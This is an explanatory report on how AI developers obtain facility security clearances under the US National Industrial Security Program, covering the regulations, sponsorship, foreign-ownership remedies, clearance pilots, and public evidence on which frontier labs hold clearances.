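# Facility Security Clearances for AI Developers under the US National Industrial Security Program

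## What is a facility clearance and who runs the system?

A facility clearance is the US government's determination that a company is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. It is part of the National Industrial Security Program, the federal program that protects classified information held by companies, universities and other private bodies. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), or "the rule", sets out the program's requirements for companies in Title 32, Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, runs the program day to day for most of the government.

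A facility clearance applies to a company, not a building, and the rule's term for it is an "entity eligibility determination". The rule does not define AI. A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) is subject to the same rule as a shipyard or a university laboratory once it takes on work that involves classified information.

### What makes information classified

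Information is classified when the government has determined, under Executive Order 13526 or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that it needs protection from unauthorized disclosure in the interest of national security, and has designated it accordingly. A training method that a company keeps secret is not necessarily classified, even if it could cause harm if misused.

Under the executive order, the first decision to classify something ("original classification") belongs to government officials who hold written authority to make it. The official picks one of three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, and must be able to identify or describe that harm:

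- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Companies practice derivative classification, not original classification. When employees restate or build on classified material in a new document, they mark that document to match the source or follow a government guide.

For nuclear information, the rule uses a category called Restricted Data, which it defines by subject rather than by an official's estimate of harm. The category covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material and its use in producing energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Other categories add conditions to a classification level. They include sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs.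 A company with a Top Secret facility clearance does not automatically qualify for either.

Controlled unclassified information is often confused with classified information. It is government-related information that a law, regulation or policy requires or permits agencies to protect, but by definition it is not classified. It also excludes information in a company's own systems that did not come from an agency and that the company did not create or hold for one.

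Confidential, the lowest of the three levels, may eventually be eliminated. At a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, an attendee asked what analysis the government had done on the effect of eliminating it. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the only answer was that the office would pass the question to a program manager. The level was still in the rule in July 2026.

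### Why companies hold it, and where the rule came from

Companies hold classified information because they need it to do some of the work the government buys. According to DCSA (2026), they need it for contracts, programs, bids, and research and development. The rule covers licenses, grants, and cooperative research agreements as well as ordinary procurement, and it applies from the preparation of a bid until the work ends.

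The rule also defines access broadly, as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. A company therefore falls under the rule even when its task requires no classified knowledge, if reasonable physical measures cannot keep its people from seeing or hearing classified information. By inference, a lab could come under the program because its engineers maintain unclassified software in a room full of screens showing classified information.

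Before the 1990s, an estimated 21 agencies each set their own requirements, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that issued the present rule. Even the type of safe a company needed for the same item could vary from contract to contract. In April 1990, President George Bush directed the National Security Council to explore a single program, and Executive Order 12829 created one in January 1993.

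Two regulations now carry out that order. 32 CFR Part 2004 sets the rules for the government agencies that run the program, and 32 CFR Part 117 sets the rules for companies. Part 117 began as a manual outside the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Defense made it a regulation effective February 24, 2021, and gave contractors six months to comply. The department's own contractors had 18 months to start reporting their cleared employees' foreign travel, which was a new requirement.

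The Department of Defense says industry must comply with these requirements "when bound by contract", so working in a sensitive field does not by itself subject a company to them. The contracting agency puts a security clause in the contract. A company that DCSA oversees also signs a security agreement, under which it accepts inspection and either side can withdraw on 30 days' notice.

### Who does what

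Five agencies hold security authority under the program. Their shares follow the kind of information involved:

- The Department of Defense, which has also styled itself the Department of War since 2025, issues the rule and has the largest population of contractors.
- The Department of Energy keeps authority over access to information classified under the Atomic Energy Act.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar authority for its own programs.
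- The Director of National Intelligence controls access to intelligence sources and methods, including sensitive compartmented information.
- The Department of Homeland Security handles classified information that the government shares to protect critical infrastructure.

The last two came later. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, and an executive order added Homeland Security in 2015. A revision of Part 2004 then included both in the agencies' instructions, as PubKGroup's *NARA Revises National Industrial Security Program* reported. Homeland Security has a limited role. Its approval of a company under the infrastructure program does not count as a facility clearance, and the department relies on Defense for ordinary industrial security services.

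This division could matter to an AI developer. If the Department of Defense had cleared a lab, and the lab then wanted to test a model against nuclear weapons data, it would still need to meet the Department of Energy's requirements for that data.

DCSA took its present form in 2019, when three organizations merged. It decides whether companies are eligible, authorizes their classified computer systems and reviews their security, for Defense and for 35 other agencies that have agreements with the department. *Industrial Security* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists these agencies. They include GAO itself and two of the five security agencies, Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. DCSA estimates that its work covers 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts, so a frontier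 lab that sought a clearance would most likely deal with DCSA.

Guidance on what a particular contract should keep secret comes from the contracting agency, the government body whose contract requires the access, not from DCSA. The agency determines that the work needs classified information and supplies the contract security specification (form DD 254), which specifies what is classified and how the company must handle it. The agency can also impose safeguards beyond those in the rule. A company cannot enter the program on its own initiative, so the contracting agency or a company that already holds a clearance must sponsor it.

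The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the agencies. It issues Part 2004, hears complaints from contractors and chairs the advisory committee where government and industry representatives debate policy. The National Security Council gives overall direction.

### Four permissions that people confuse

"Cleared" can mean at least four things, and a company or person may have one without the others.

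| Permission | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | The company is eligible for classified information up to a stated level | Authority to store any of it |
| Personnel clearance | An individual is eligible up to a stated level | Access to any particular document |
| Safeguarding approval | The company may keep classified material on its own premises | Permission to process the material on a computer |
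| System authorization | A specific computer system may process classified information | Use of the company's other systems |

A facility clearance can be narrower than it appears in the table, because the Code of Federal Regulations allows a security agency to limit it to specific contracts, sponsoring agencies or circumstances. To see a classified document, a person needs a personnel clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that someone who already holds the information has determined that the person's task requires it.

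A hypothetical company, "the example lab", shows that a company can need some of these permissions without the others. The lab is a Delaware public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. It has nine directors (two of them not US citizens), a foreign sovereign fund as a minority investor, and 3,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are not US citizens. If a contracting agency wants 20 of the lab's engineers to test a model on Secret data at a government site, the lab needs a Secret facility clearance and the engineers need personnel clearances. If all the material stays at the government site, the lab needs neither safeguarding approval nor its own authorized system. Without safeguarding approval, an engineer who took a classified printout back to the lab's office would commit a violation, even though both the engineer and the lab are cleared.

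An individual can also have access to classified information when their company has no clearance. An agency may grant that access directly, under its own authority, and the rule places such grants outside the program. If one of the example lab's directors advised an agency on those terms before the lab was cleared, the director could read classified papers, but the lab could not receive them.

Most companies that hold a clearance store no classified information themselves. DCSA officials told GAO that about 8,000 facilities are "access elsewhere" facilities, whose staff see classified information only at government sites or other contractors' premises. That is close to two-thirds of the facilities in the program.

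System authorization is a separate technical judgment, in which DCSA's specialists examine a system's security controls and decide whether it may process classified information. At the March 2026 meeting, the agency said the process took an average of 64 days, against a limit of 90. It had authorized 548 systems so far that fiscal year.

Cloud services complicate facility clearances because one company does the work on computers that another company owns. The defense authorization act for 2025 set up a pilot of "Classified Infrastructure as a Service", in which small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems without building expensive facilities of their own. DCSA described a version with no data storage at the user's site and a single authorization for connecting to cloud environments and networks. According to the Information Security Oversight Office,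 several other defense offices must be satisfied before DCSA will assess such a service. Nothing in the minutes suggests that renting an authorized service gives the customer a facility clearance.

### How large the program is

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO, which took the figure from a November 2024 DCSA overview. The total has hardly changed since the 2020 notice, which also gave about 12,500. It includes headquarters, divisions, subsidiaries and branch offices, so the number of separate corporate groups must be smaller. The same overview listed 5,500 classified computer systems. In March 2026 DCSA reported about 4,550 and explained that it had removed duplicate entries, so the drop is weak evidence that companies are doing less classified computing.

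The staff is small for that load. In fiscal year 2025 DCSA had 479 people on industrial security, up from 403 the year before. Of these, 329 worked in the field, or one for about every 38 facilities. Spending rose from $102.8 million in fiscal 2023 to $163.2 million in 2025. Part of the increase went to developing a new data system, and 42 of the 76 added staff went to headquarters, partly for a new duty to vet the foreign ownership of defense contractors more widely. DCSA's work on vetting individuals is much larger, at roughly $1.2 to $1.3 billion a year in the agency's first four years.

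### Has the rule changed?

On December 13, 2023, the Department of Defense proposed revisions to Part 117 in *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (2023). The proposal responded to public comments on the 2020 rule and addressed, among other things, the guidance and costs for the reports that cleared people must make about themselves. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *DoD Proposes Amendments to National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2023), quotes the department as saying that the changes "create no additional requirements" and notes a clarification that the program is distinct from the rules on controlled unclassified information.

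Comments on the proposal closed on February 12, 2024, and no final version is known to have followed. As of July 17, 2026, the rule's general provisions showed no amendment later than August 2021, so the proposal was probably still pending then. The rule may have changed since, so a company about to rely on a particular paragraph should check the current Code.

Larger changes are under discussion. Industry members of the advisory committee have begun an effort called "NISP 2.0", and in March 2026 they expected to deliver recommendations within about four months. The department was also circulating a revision of the manual its own offices follow for the program.

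Another proposal could affect AI companies that have no clearance. In May 2026 the department proposed a procurement rule that would require many contractors with defense contracts above $5 million to disclose foreign ownership and influence to DCSA, even for unclassified work. The National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) reports that commercial products and services would generally be exempt, but that a senior official could demand disclosure for certain commercial contracts involving sensitive data or systems. The proposal would not change Part 117, and making the disclosure would not move a company closer to a facility clearance.

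## How does a company get a facility clearance?

To get a facility clearance, a company needs a sponsor, documents about who owns and runs it, and personnel clearances for its senior officials. DCSA then decides whether the company meets nine conditions. The government charges no fee, but the company pays to comply with the rule.

### Finding a sponsor

A company "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination," according to section 117.9 of the rule (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). A contracting agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it. The sponsor can act at any stage where the company needs classified access to take part, including bidding.

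The sponsor has to show that the access serves a legitimate US or foreign government requirement. According to Ashley Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* (2026), an article for the job board ClearedJobs.Net, DCSA expects an agency that has already awarded a contract to send the contract security specification and the statement of work. For a bid, DCSA expects the agency to send the solicitation's number and dates, the classification level, the agency's authorization for access before award, and an early version of the specification.

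A 2022 DCSA briefing that Jones cites lists five common reasons for rejecting a request. Some requests are rejected because the sponsor shows no obvious reason for classified access, or because the solicitation doesn't require such access before award. The other reasons are a missing authorization, an incorrect security specification, and a request that contradicts the specification.

A cleared company that plans to subcontract classified work must check whether the subcontractor has a clearance. If it has none, the cleared company must ask the subcontractor's security agency to start the clearance process. The subcontractor can usually bid in the meantime, as long as preparing the bid requires no classified information. If the decision comes too late for that bid, the agency can continue processing the subcontractor for future work.

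The main contractor needs a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even when only the subcontractors will see classified information. A lab that won a classified contract therefore could not avoid the process by passing all the classified work to a cleared partner. Presumably, the lab could avoid it if the partner held the contract and the lab supplied an unclassified model.

Many government jobs require background checks but not access to classified information. According to Jones, DCSA discontinues applications based on a need to enter a military base, fill a sensitive computing post or pass a suitability check. So a frontier lab could not get a clearance merely because it wanted government help protecting its model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model) from foreign spies. It would need government work that involved classified information.

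A contracting agency, but not a cleared company, can also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract. The agency must describe a compelling need, explain why it wants the limit and formally accept the risk. DCSA will then confirm the clearance only to that agency, and will end it when the need ends. The company must still meet the rule's other requirements, including those on foreign ownership. The rule has a separate type of limited clearance for companies with unresolved foreign ownership problems.

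### The nine conditions

Section 117.9 sets nine conditions, which a company must meet at the start and continue to meet for as long as it holds the clearance:

1. It needs classified access for a legitimate government requirement, and the access is consistent with US national security interests.
2. It exists under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, a US territory or a federally acknowledged tribe.
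3. Its location is in the United States or a US territory.
4. It has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business.
5. Its senior management official, facility security officer and insider threat official hold personnel clearances, and the government has not excluded them from its contracts.
6. It is not under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that a clearance would be inconsistent with the national interest.
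7. It has enough cleared employees to carry out the rule.
8. It does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.
9. It meets any other access requirements that its security agency, a law or a government-wide policy imposes.

A company can check some of these requirements itself, such as where it is incorporated, but others depend on the government's judgment. The rule expressly leaves decisions about foreign influence and unacceptable risk to the security agency, and section 117.9 gives no numerical threshold for either. The section also does not define a "record of integrity", so a lab facing lawsuits could not tell from the text alone whether they would count against it.

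None of the nine conditions prevents a nonprofit or public benefit corporation from holding a clearance or limits the share of a company's workforce that can be foreign. Condition 5 covers three named officials, and condition 7 requires only enough cleared people to run the security program. The example lab's 1,000 non-citizens would not by themselves make it ineligible, although DCSA could consider them when assessing risk.

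### From sponsorship to decision

Before the process begins, the company needs a Commercial and Government Entity code, an identifier it can get through the government's contractor registration site. Jones quotes a DCSA warning that starting without one can lead to "significant delays or discontinuation."

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email with two deadlines. Both count weekends and holidays.

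By day 20, the company must submit its governance documents and forms. The package includes:

- a chart of its ownership, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent
- DD Form 441, the company's security agreement with the government
- Standard Form 328, on which the company discloses its foreign interests
- a list of key management personnel
- written appointments of the facility security officer and the insider threat official

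DCSA reviews the package and opens investigation requests for the people who need clearances. By day 45, those people must have completed their requests and submitted electronic fingerprints. If a company files on day 20, DCSA's review takes up part of the 25 days left for this step. Jones advises calling the agency if the requests haven't arrived by about day 30. DCSA's current page gives day 45 as the deadline for both the requests and the fingerprints, though some guides still mention a 14-day grace period for fingerprints from a 2021 DCSA handbook.

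These deadlines apply to the company and do not set a date for DCSA's decision. An executive whose last clearance ended more than 24 months ago must complete a full new questionnaire, and a delay in clearing any one of the required officials can delay the company's clearance. The company can also put forward engineers and other employees who will need access for a bid. DCSA will process them at the same time, but the company's clearance does not depend on theirs. These employees cannot see classified information until both they and the company are cleared.

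DCSA must also assess risk. Part 2004, the regulation for the agencies, requires a security agency to consider all information relevant to whether a company's access would pose an unacceptable risk, according to the text on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations. A complete package therefore does not guarantee approval. DCSA also gives the company an orientation on its duties under the program.

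DCSA can grant an interim clearance at its sole discretion while the full investigations continue. Section 117.9 sets no criteria for this. According to Jones, the 2021 handbook required that the company have no unresolved foreign ownership, that its key managers have clearances at the interim level, and that it have completed the orientation. An interim clearance limits access, and DCSA will withdraw it if the company cannot or will not finish the process.

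A final clearance lasts until DCSA terminates or revokes it, or the company asks to give it up. The other security agencies must generally accept a final clearance at the appropriate level without repeating the process, but this requirement does not cover interim clearances. The company cannot use the clearance in its advertising, though it can advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

### Who counts as key management

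DCSA requires personnel clearances for the senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat official at every company. One person can hold more than one of these posts. The facility security officer and the insider threat official must be US citizens and employees of the company.

The rule, as Jones quotes it, extends key management beyond those three to anyone who holds a majority interest or has "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide" matters affecting the company's management or its classified work. Jones reads this to include a silent investor with a veto on the board. The company proposes a list, and DCSA decides who on it must hold a clearance and whom the company may instead exclude from classified information.

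To exclude someone, the company's governing board adopts a formal resolution, using wording prescribed by the rule, and sends DCSA a copy. For temporary exclusions, section 117.9 requires the board to affirm that the person doesn't need the company's classified information, won't receive any of it, and "can be effectively and formally excluded" from it. The board can also exclude someone only from information above their clearance, so a director with a Secret clearance can still see Secret material while the company handles Top Secret.

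An exclusion resolution puts DCSA's decision into effect but cannot replace it, so a board could not avoid an investigation of a powerful director just by voting to exclude them. The company must also be able to keep the excluded director away from classified information. That would probably mean preparing separate board papers for classified matters and having the director leave meetings when those matters are discussed.

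Temporary exclusions are for changes at a company that already has a facility clearance. If a lab replaced its chief executive, the new one could run the company while waiting for a personnel clearance, as long as another employee with the right clearance could perform the chief executive's duties under the program. The board could not temporarily exclude the facility security officer or the insider threat official, because a cleared employee must hold each post at all times.

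Some key managers never use their clearances. For example, an insider threat official must hold one but might never attend a classified meeting, according to Jones.

### Parents and subsidiaries

DCSA processes a parent company and its subsidiary separately. If DCSA requires the parent to have a clearance too, its level must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

Under the Part 2004 text on CustomsMobile, a parent company must generally be eligible before the security agency will consider its subsidiaries. But if a subsidiary will do all the classified work, the agency may exclude the parent from classified information and clear only the subsidiary.

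This option gives a company with a complicated structure a reason to create a separate subsidiary for classified work. The subsidiary can have a small board of US citizens, while foreign directors remain at the parent. Fewer executives need investigations, and most of the parent's staff can stay outside the program. A branch office, such as a Washington office that a lab opened for classified work, would not have the same effect. It would belong to the same legal entity as the head office, which must have a clearance at least as high as that of any of its branches.

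DCSA can see who owns a subsidiary because the ownership chart runs to the top of the corporate group. The subsidiary needs its own senior management official, security officials and cleared staff. If it shares premises with a cleared parent or another cleared subsidiary, the companies can share security services under a written agreement that DCSA approves.

Excluding a parent company from classified access limits its ability to supervise its subsidiary. The parent can still appoint the subsidiary's directors and approve its budget, but it cannot examine the classified work. For an AI developer, this could mean that the people who trained a model could not learn how it had failed in a classified test.

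A company can also form a joint venture with a defense company, but the venture can get a clearance only if it is a separate legal entity rather than just a contract between the two. It must also have won a classified contract or found a sponsor, and must appoint its own security officials or other key managers.

### Foreign ownership

On Standard Form 328, a company discloses how foreign interests could influence it, including through foreign shareholdings, non-citizens in senior positions, and contracts, debts and income from abroad. A minority stake matters even if the holder cannot outvote the other owners, because influence can also come from the right to choose a director or from a loan the company depends on. A revised form became mandatory for new applications on May 12, 2025. According to the law firm's press release *Wiley Updates DCSA and FOCI Handbook for 2025* (2025), the new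 form requires more detail on ownership structures, debt, and foreign research or outsourcing ties, and lowers the threshold for reporting foreign revenue to 15 percent. Jones reports that vague answers about foreign contracts are the most common reason DCSA sends the form back.

The remedy depends on how much power the foreign interest has. If a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution can be enough. In it, the directors acknowledge the shareholding and commit to keeping the shareholder away from classified information. If the shareholder has a right to a seat but does not control the company, the usual remedy is a security control agreement, which adds government-approved outside directors and a security committee of the board. If the foreign owner does control the company, a special security agreement allows it to remain represented on the board under stricter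 limits. Under this agreement, the government must also consider whether access to especially sensitive categories, such as Top Secret, serves the national interest. The Information Security Oversight Office explains that the security agency makes this decision alongside the clearance decision, but that the company must wait longer if another agency has to agree, as with Restricted Data. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives up most of its control to government-approved US citizens and keeps little more than its financial interest.

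### How many applications succeed

DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent because something is missing or incomplete, according to Jones, who cites the agency's December 2025 newsletter. The newsletter lists three main causes: ownership charts, answers on Standard Form 328, and lists of key managers that contradict the company's governance documents. The most avoidable mistake is sending a chart of staff and their managers when DCSA wants a chart of companies and their owners.

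An earlier DCSA memo, effective March 1, 2023, measured sponsorship requests and company packages separately:

| Type of submission | Average number of submission cycles | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship request | 1.93 | 53% |
| Package for a first clearance or an upgrade | 2.5 | 70% |
| DCSA's target | 1.1 | 15% |

The 67 percent figure combines different types of package, so it does not show an improvement since 2023. Both sets of figures suggest that a first attempt usually fails on paperwork. They do not show how many companies DCSA eventually refuses because, as Jones points out, returning a package is not the same as rejecting it. Under the 2023 memo, DCSA stops processing a package if the company resubmits it with the same defects, though the sponsorship remains in place.

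According to Jones, the agency's fiscal 2027 budget justification lists 1,132 clearances issued in fiscal 2025. Pending cases fell to 247 that year, from 307 and 482 in the earlier counts. The trend in clearances issued is less clear because two older budget documents give the same figure, 831, for different years.

None of these numbers measures how long an application takes. A falling backlog could mean that DCSA was making decisions faster, returning more packages, or receiving fewer. The agency says it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." Outside events can also stop the work. During the fall 2025 lapse in federal funding, DCSA's *Voice of Industry* (2025), a newsletter for security officers, announced on October 31 that the agency would begin processing facility clearances for companies supporting "excepted activities", the work that the government continues during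 a shutdown. Other applicants presumably had to wait.

The government is trying to reduce the errors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has developed software that helps companies prepare applications. A DARPA spokesperson told ClearanceJobs that it was "currently a preparatory tool only", so it does not submit anything to DCSA's systems. DCSA also plans to use its new data system for "rapid, risk-tiered" clearances. However, Jones, citing GAO, writes that the part that handles facility clearances is not due until fiscal 2028.

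### Getting cleared before there is a contract

The sponsorship requirement creates what an analysis on Mondaq (2026) calls a "catch-22" for newcomers. A company may need classified information to understand what the military wants and to show that its product would help. But without a classified requirement, it may be unable to find a sponsor and get that information. Established defense contractors do not face this obstacle because they already have clearances.

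Through a pilot program called BRIDGES, DARPA sponsored companies for clearances before they had won any classified work. The program sought small businesses and other companies new to defense that wanted to do classified work but had no clearance (DARPA, 2024). MeriTalk (2025) reported that the pilot selected 19 small businesses for clearances valid through September 2026. The companies also attended quarterly meetings and had access to secure facilities, where they could talk to defense program offices.

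On September 24, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Department of Defense office that buys commercial technology for the military, opened a larger, 36-month pilot called Classified Access to Address Critical Technology (CLASS ACT). Holland & Knight's *The Pentagon's New Program To Help Companies Obtain A Facility Security Clearance* (2026) explains that DIU will sponsor the companies it selects for Top Secret clearances before a specific contracting requirement exists. Applicants send a white paper of up to five pages. Those selected should expect at least $2,500 for their work on a prototype agreement, and a successful prototype can lead to a production contract.

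CLASS ACT changes who sponsors a company and when, but DCSA still decides whether to grant the clearance. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026), Sarah Pearson, who leads the program at DIU, told reporters that DIU would hold each company's clearance for more than one year if DCSA approved it, but declined to give the exact period. A company that has not won classified work by the end of that period could need another sponsor.

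The first round is too narrow for most AI developers. It covers sensors and weapons for defending ships and ports against unmanned vehicles. A technology company must:

- have no current or previous facility clearance
- qualify as a nontraditional defense contractor
- have a product that it has tested in an operational environment
- have raised at least $10 million in equity and booked at least $2 million in annual revenue
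- have no "adversarial capital" behind it
- have only US citizens as key management personnel

Applicants also need some record of working with the military, such as a recent award or participation in a government test. Investment firms with at least $100 million available can apply through a separate track. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Seeks Investors in Counter-Unmanned Systems Technology* reports that DIU wants these firms to finance companies during the roughly two years that can pass between the department deciding it needs a capability and starting the acquisition process.

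CLASS ACT's citizenship condition is stricter than the ordinary rule. A company with a normal sponsor can ask DCSA for permission to exclude a foreign director. On its *Work With Us* page, however, DIU tells CLASS ACT applicants to ensure that "each key management personnel has U.S. citizenship", which seems to leave no room for an exclusion. DIU plans to add topics during the 36 months, and one could cover general-purpose AI, but many frontier labs would still have trouble if the same conditions applied.

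Applications for the first round closed on October 13, 2026. By late October DIU listed no open opportunities under the program, and it is not known to have announced any selections.

The other promise is faster clearance. DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said in September 2026 that the agency was seeing a "5-to-6X decrease" in the time needed to clear startups of this kind. He attributed it to automation and to working on personnel, facility and infrastructure requirements at the same time instead of one after another. DefenseScoop's report gives neither the original clearance time nor the number of companies. The claim also concerns startups that the department had singled out as important, so it is weak evidence of how long clearance would take for a large lab with foreign investors.

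Other defense offices are offering help without changing the order of the steps. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, has started a program that guides companies through the process of getting classified access. The official in charge said a company must first find a government sponsor with an identified need, according to ExecutiveGov's *SSC's COMSO Seeks Faster Classified Industry Access via ACES*.

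### The example lab applies

Suppose a contracting agency sponsors the example lab, whose figures are invented, for a Secret facility clearance so that 20 of its engineers can test a model on Secret data. The lab meets the second and third conditions because it is incorporated in Delaware and located in the United States. Its chief executive, a US citizen, becomes the senior management official, and the lab appoints two other US citizens as facility security officer and insider threat official.

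The first difficulty is the lab's ownership. The nonprofit controls the lab, so DCSA has to consider it too. If DCSA requires the nonprofit to have a clearance, that clearance must be at least Secret, and the nonprofit must have cleared officials of its own. If DCSA instead allows the lab to exclude the nonprofit, the application becomes simpler, but the nonprofit's board could not read the classified test results, even when voting on whether the lab should keep the contract. That would be a serious limitation for a nonprofit meant to supervise the safety of the lab's models. A cleared person who sat on both boards might know the results and still be unable to share them with the rest of the nonprofit's board.

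The two foreign directors can influence the lab's management, so they belong on the list of key management personnel. They cannot hold ordinary personnel clearances, which are for US citizens, so the lab would ask DCSA for permission to exclude them. If DCSA agreed, the board would pass the resolutions and the seven remaining directors would handle any classified business, subject to their own clearances or exclusions. The request would be harder to justify if one of the two chaired the board or led the committee that approved new models for release. If DCSA refused, the lab would have to change those directors' roles, replace them or move the classified work to a subsidiary.

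The sovereign fund's rights would matter more than the size of its stake. If the fund held 6 percent of the shares and had no right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough. If it had the right to appoint one of the two foreign directors, DCSA would be more likely to require a security control agreement. A veto over the lab's budget or a large contract to build data centers in the fund's home country would raise further questions, and the lab would have to disclose either one. Until the lab and DCSA agreed on a remedy, the lab would probably not qualify for an interim clearance that would let its engineers start early.

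The lab could instead create a subsidiary with five US citizens as directors and transfer the 20 engineers to it, along with a small security staff. DCSA could then exclude the lab and the nonprofit as parents. The foreign directors would have no seat on the subsidiary's board, and nearly all of the lab's 3,000 employees would remain outside the program. The sovereign fund would still own part of the subsidiary indirectly, so the lab would have to disclose the fund's stake and might need a remedy. The subsidiary would need permission to use the lab's model, and its engineers could report only unclassified findings to the colleagues at the lab who would have to fix any faults.

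## Which AI developers do classified work, and when do they need a clearance?

Several frontier labs do classified work, but the public evidence rarely shows which of them hold facility clearances. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which describes a team that manages its facility clearances. OpenAI says some of its staff have personnel clearances. Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection have agreed to put AI on the Department of Defense's classified networks, but a model can run on such a network even if its developer has no clearance.

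A developer needs a facility clearance when its staff must access classified information to carry out a contract. It does not need one if another company runs the model and the developer's staff see nothing classified.

### Why the record is thin

A company cannot use its facility clearance to promote itself, so a lab can say little about its clearance when it announces government business. The ban does not cover advertisements for cleared jobs, which are often the best available evidence that a lab has a clearance. They are not proof, because a company may recruit security staff long before DCSA clears it.

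The wording of the announcements adds to the confusion. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (March 2026) reported that, according to Pentagon officials, xAI and ChatGPT were "cleared for use in classified systems." That phrase describes the approval of a product and does not mean that DCSA has cleared the company behind it.

The table grades the evidence for each main developer.

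| Developer | What is documented | Type of evidence | Facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A team that manages its facility clearances; a Top Secret clearance noted in a court ruling | Company statement; legal commentary | Yes, on this evidence |
| OpenAI | Cleared engineers and safety researchers; an industrial security team | Company statements | Probable, by inference |
| Google | Agreement to put AI on classified networks | Government statement; press report | Not shown by the agreement |
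| Microsoft | Agreement to put AI on classified networks | Government statement | Not shown by the agreement |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Agreement to put AI on classified networks; earlier deal for xAI's Grok model | Government statement; press report | Not shown by either deal |
| Reflection | Agreement to put AI on classified networks | Government statement | Not shown by the agreement |
| Meta | Absent from the May 2026 agreements | Government statement | Absence is not evidence either way |

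### Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have moved from seeking a clearance to holding one. An early Anthropic job advertisement, *Head of Public Sector Security*, sought someone to guide the "facility clearance process." Another, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, offered $340,000 to $400,000 for the official who directs a cleared company's protection of classified information. In August 2026 a job board carried *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, which said Anthropic's industrial security team "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances." The new employee would also stand in for the facility security officer, so Anthropic had presumably filled that post by then.

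The plural "clearances" could mean that more than one legal entity in the group holds one, or it could be a label for the team's work. The advertised job covers contracts with defense and intelligence agencies, including some that involve sensitive compartmented information. But the specialist would be the second person to join the team since the program began, so Anthropic's security staff for classified work was still small.

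Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk provides further evidence. According to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, the judge who granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*) noted that the government had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance and a $200 million contract. A court's reference to a government decision is stronger evidence than a job advertisement, although Chambers' account is secondhand.

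The supply-chain label is separate from the clearance. An appeals court upheld the label in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Anthropic was recruiting for its clearance team months after the government applied the label, which suggests that it still had its clearance in August but doesn't establish whether it has one today.

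Some people who work on Anthropic's government business don't need a clearance. For example, Anthropic listed an active clearance as an advantage, not a requirement, for a compliance job in its public-sector business.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed more about its staff's clearances than about its own clearance status. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), dated February 28, the company promised "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers helping the government" and cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop." Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) also mentioned cleared staff but attributed the information to OpenAI, so it is not independent confirmation.

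OpenAI's job advertisements suggest a lasting program. Early on, the company advertised for a *Head of Industrial Security* to build secure rooms and oversee personnel clearances. It also sought an *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* in San Francisco with expert knowledge of 32 CFR Part 117 and experience running security for defense and intelligence customers. A *Personnel Security Specialist* would process clearances for employees who "support classified government work" and maintain records in several government systems, including the National Industrial Security System, where DCSA keeps its records on cleared companies.

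In November 2026 OpenAI was advertising for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*. The manager would lead security for sensitive compartmented information and special access programs, and turn contract security specifications into company procedures. Applicants had to already hold Top Secret eligibility, access to sensitive compartmented information and a current counterintelligence polygraph.

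OpenAI does not mention a facility clearance in its February statement or in the advertisement for this manager. It probably holds one, perhaps through a subsidiary, because a contractor's employees ordinarily cannot see classified information until DCSA has cleared the company too. Alternatively, OpenAI could have been hiring while its application was pending, or agencies could have given some of its employees access directly.

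### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Department of Defense announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will provide resources to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are security categories for the department's systems. Some news reports list only seven companies because Oracle joined later that day.

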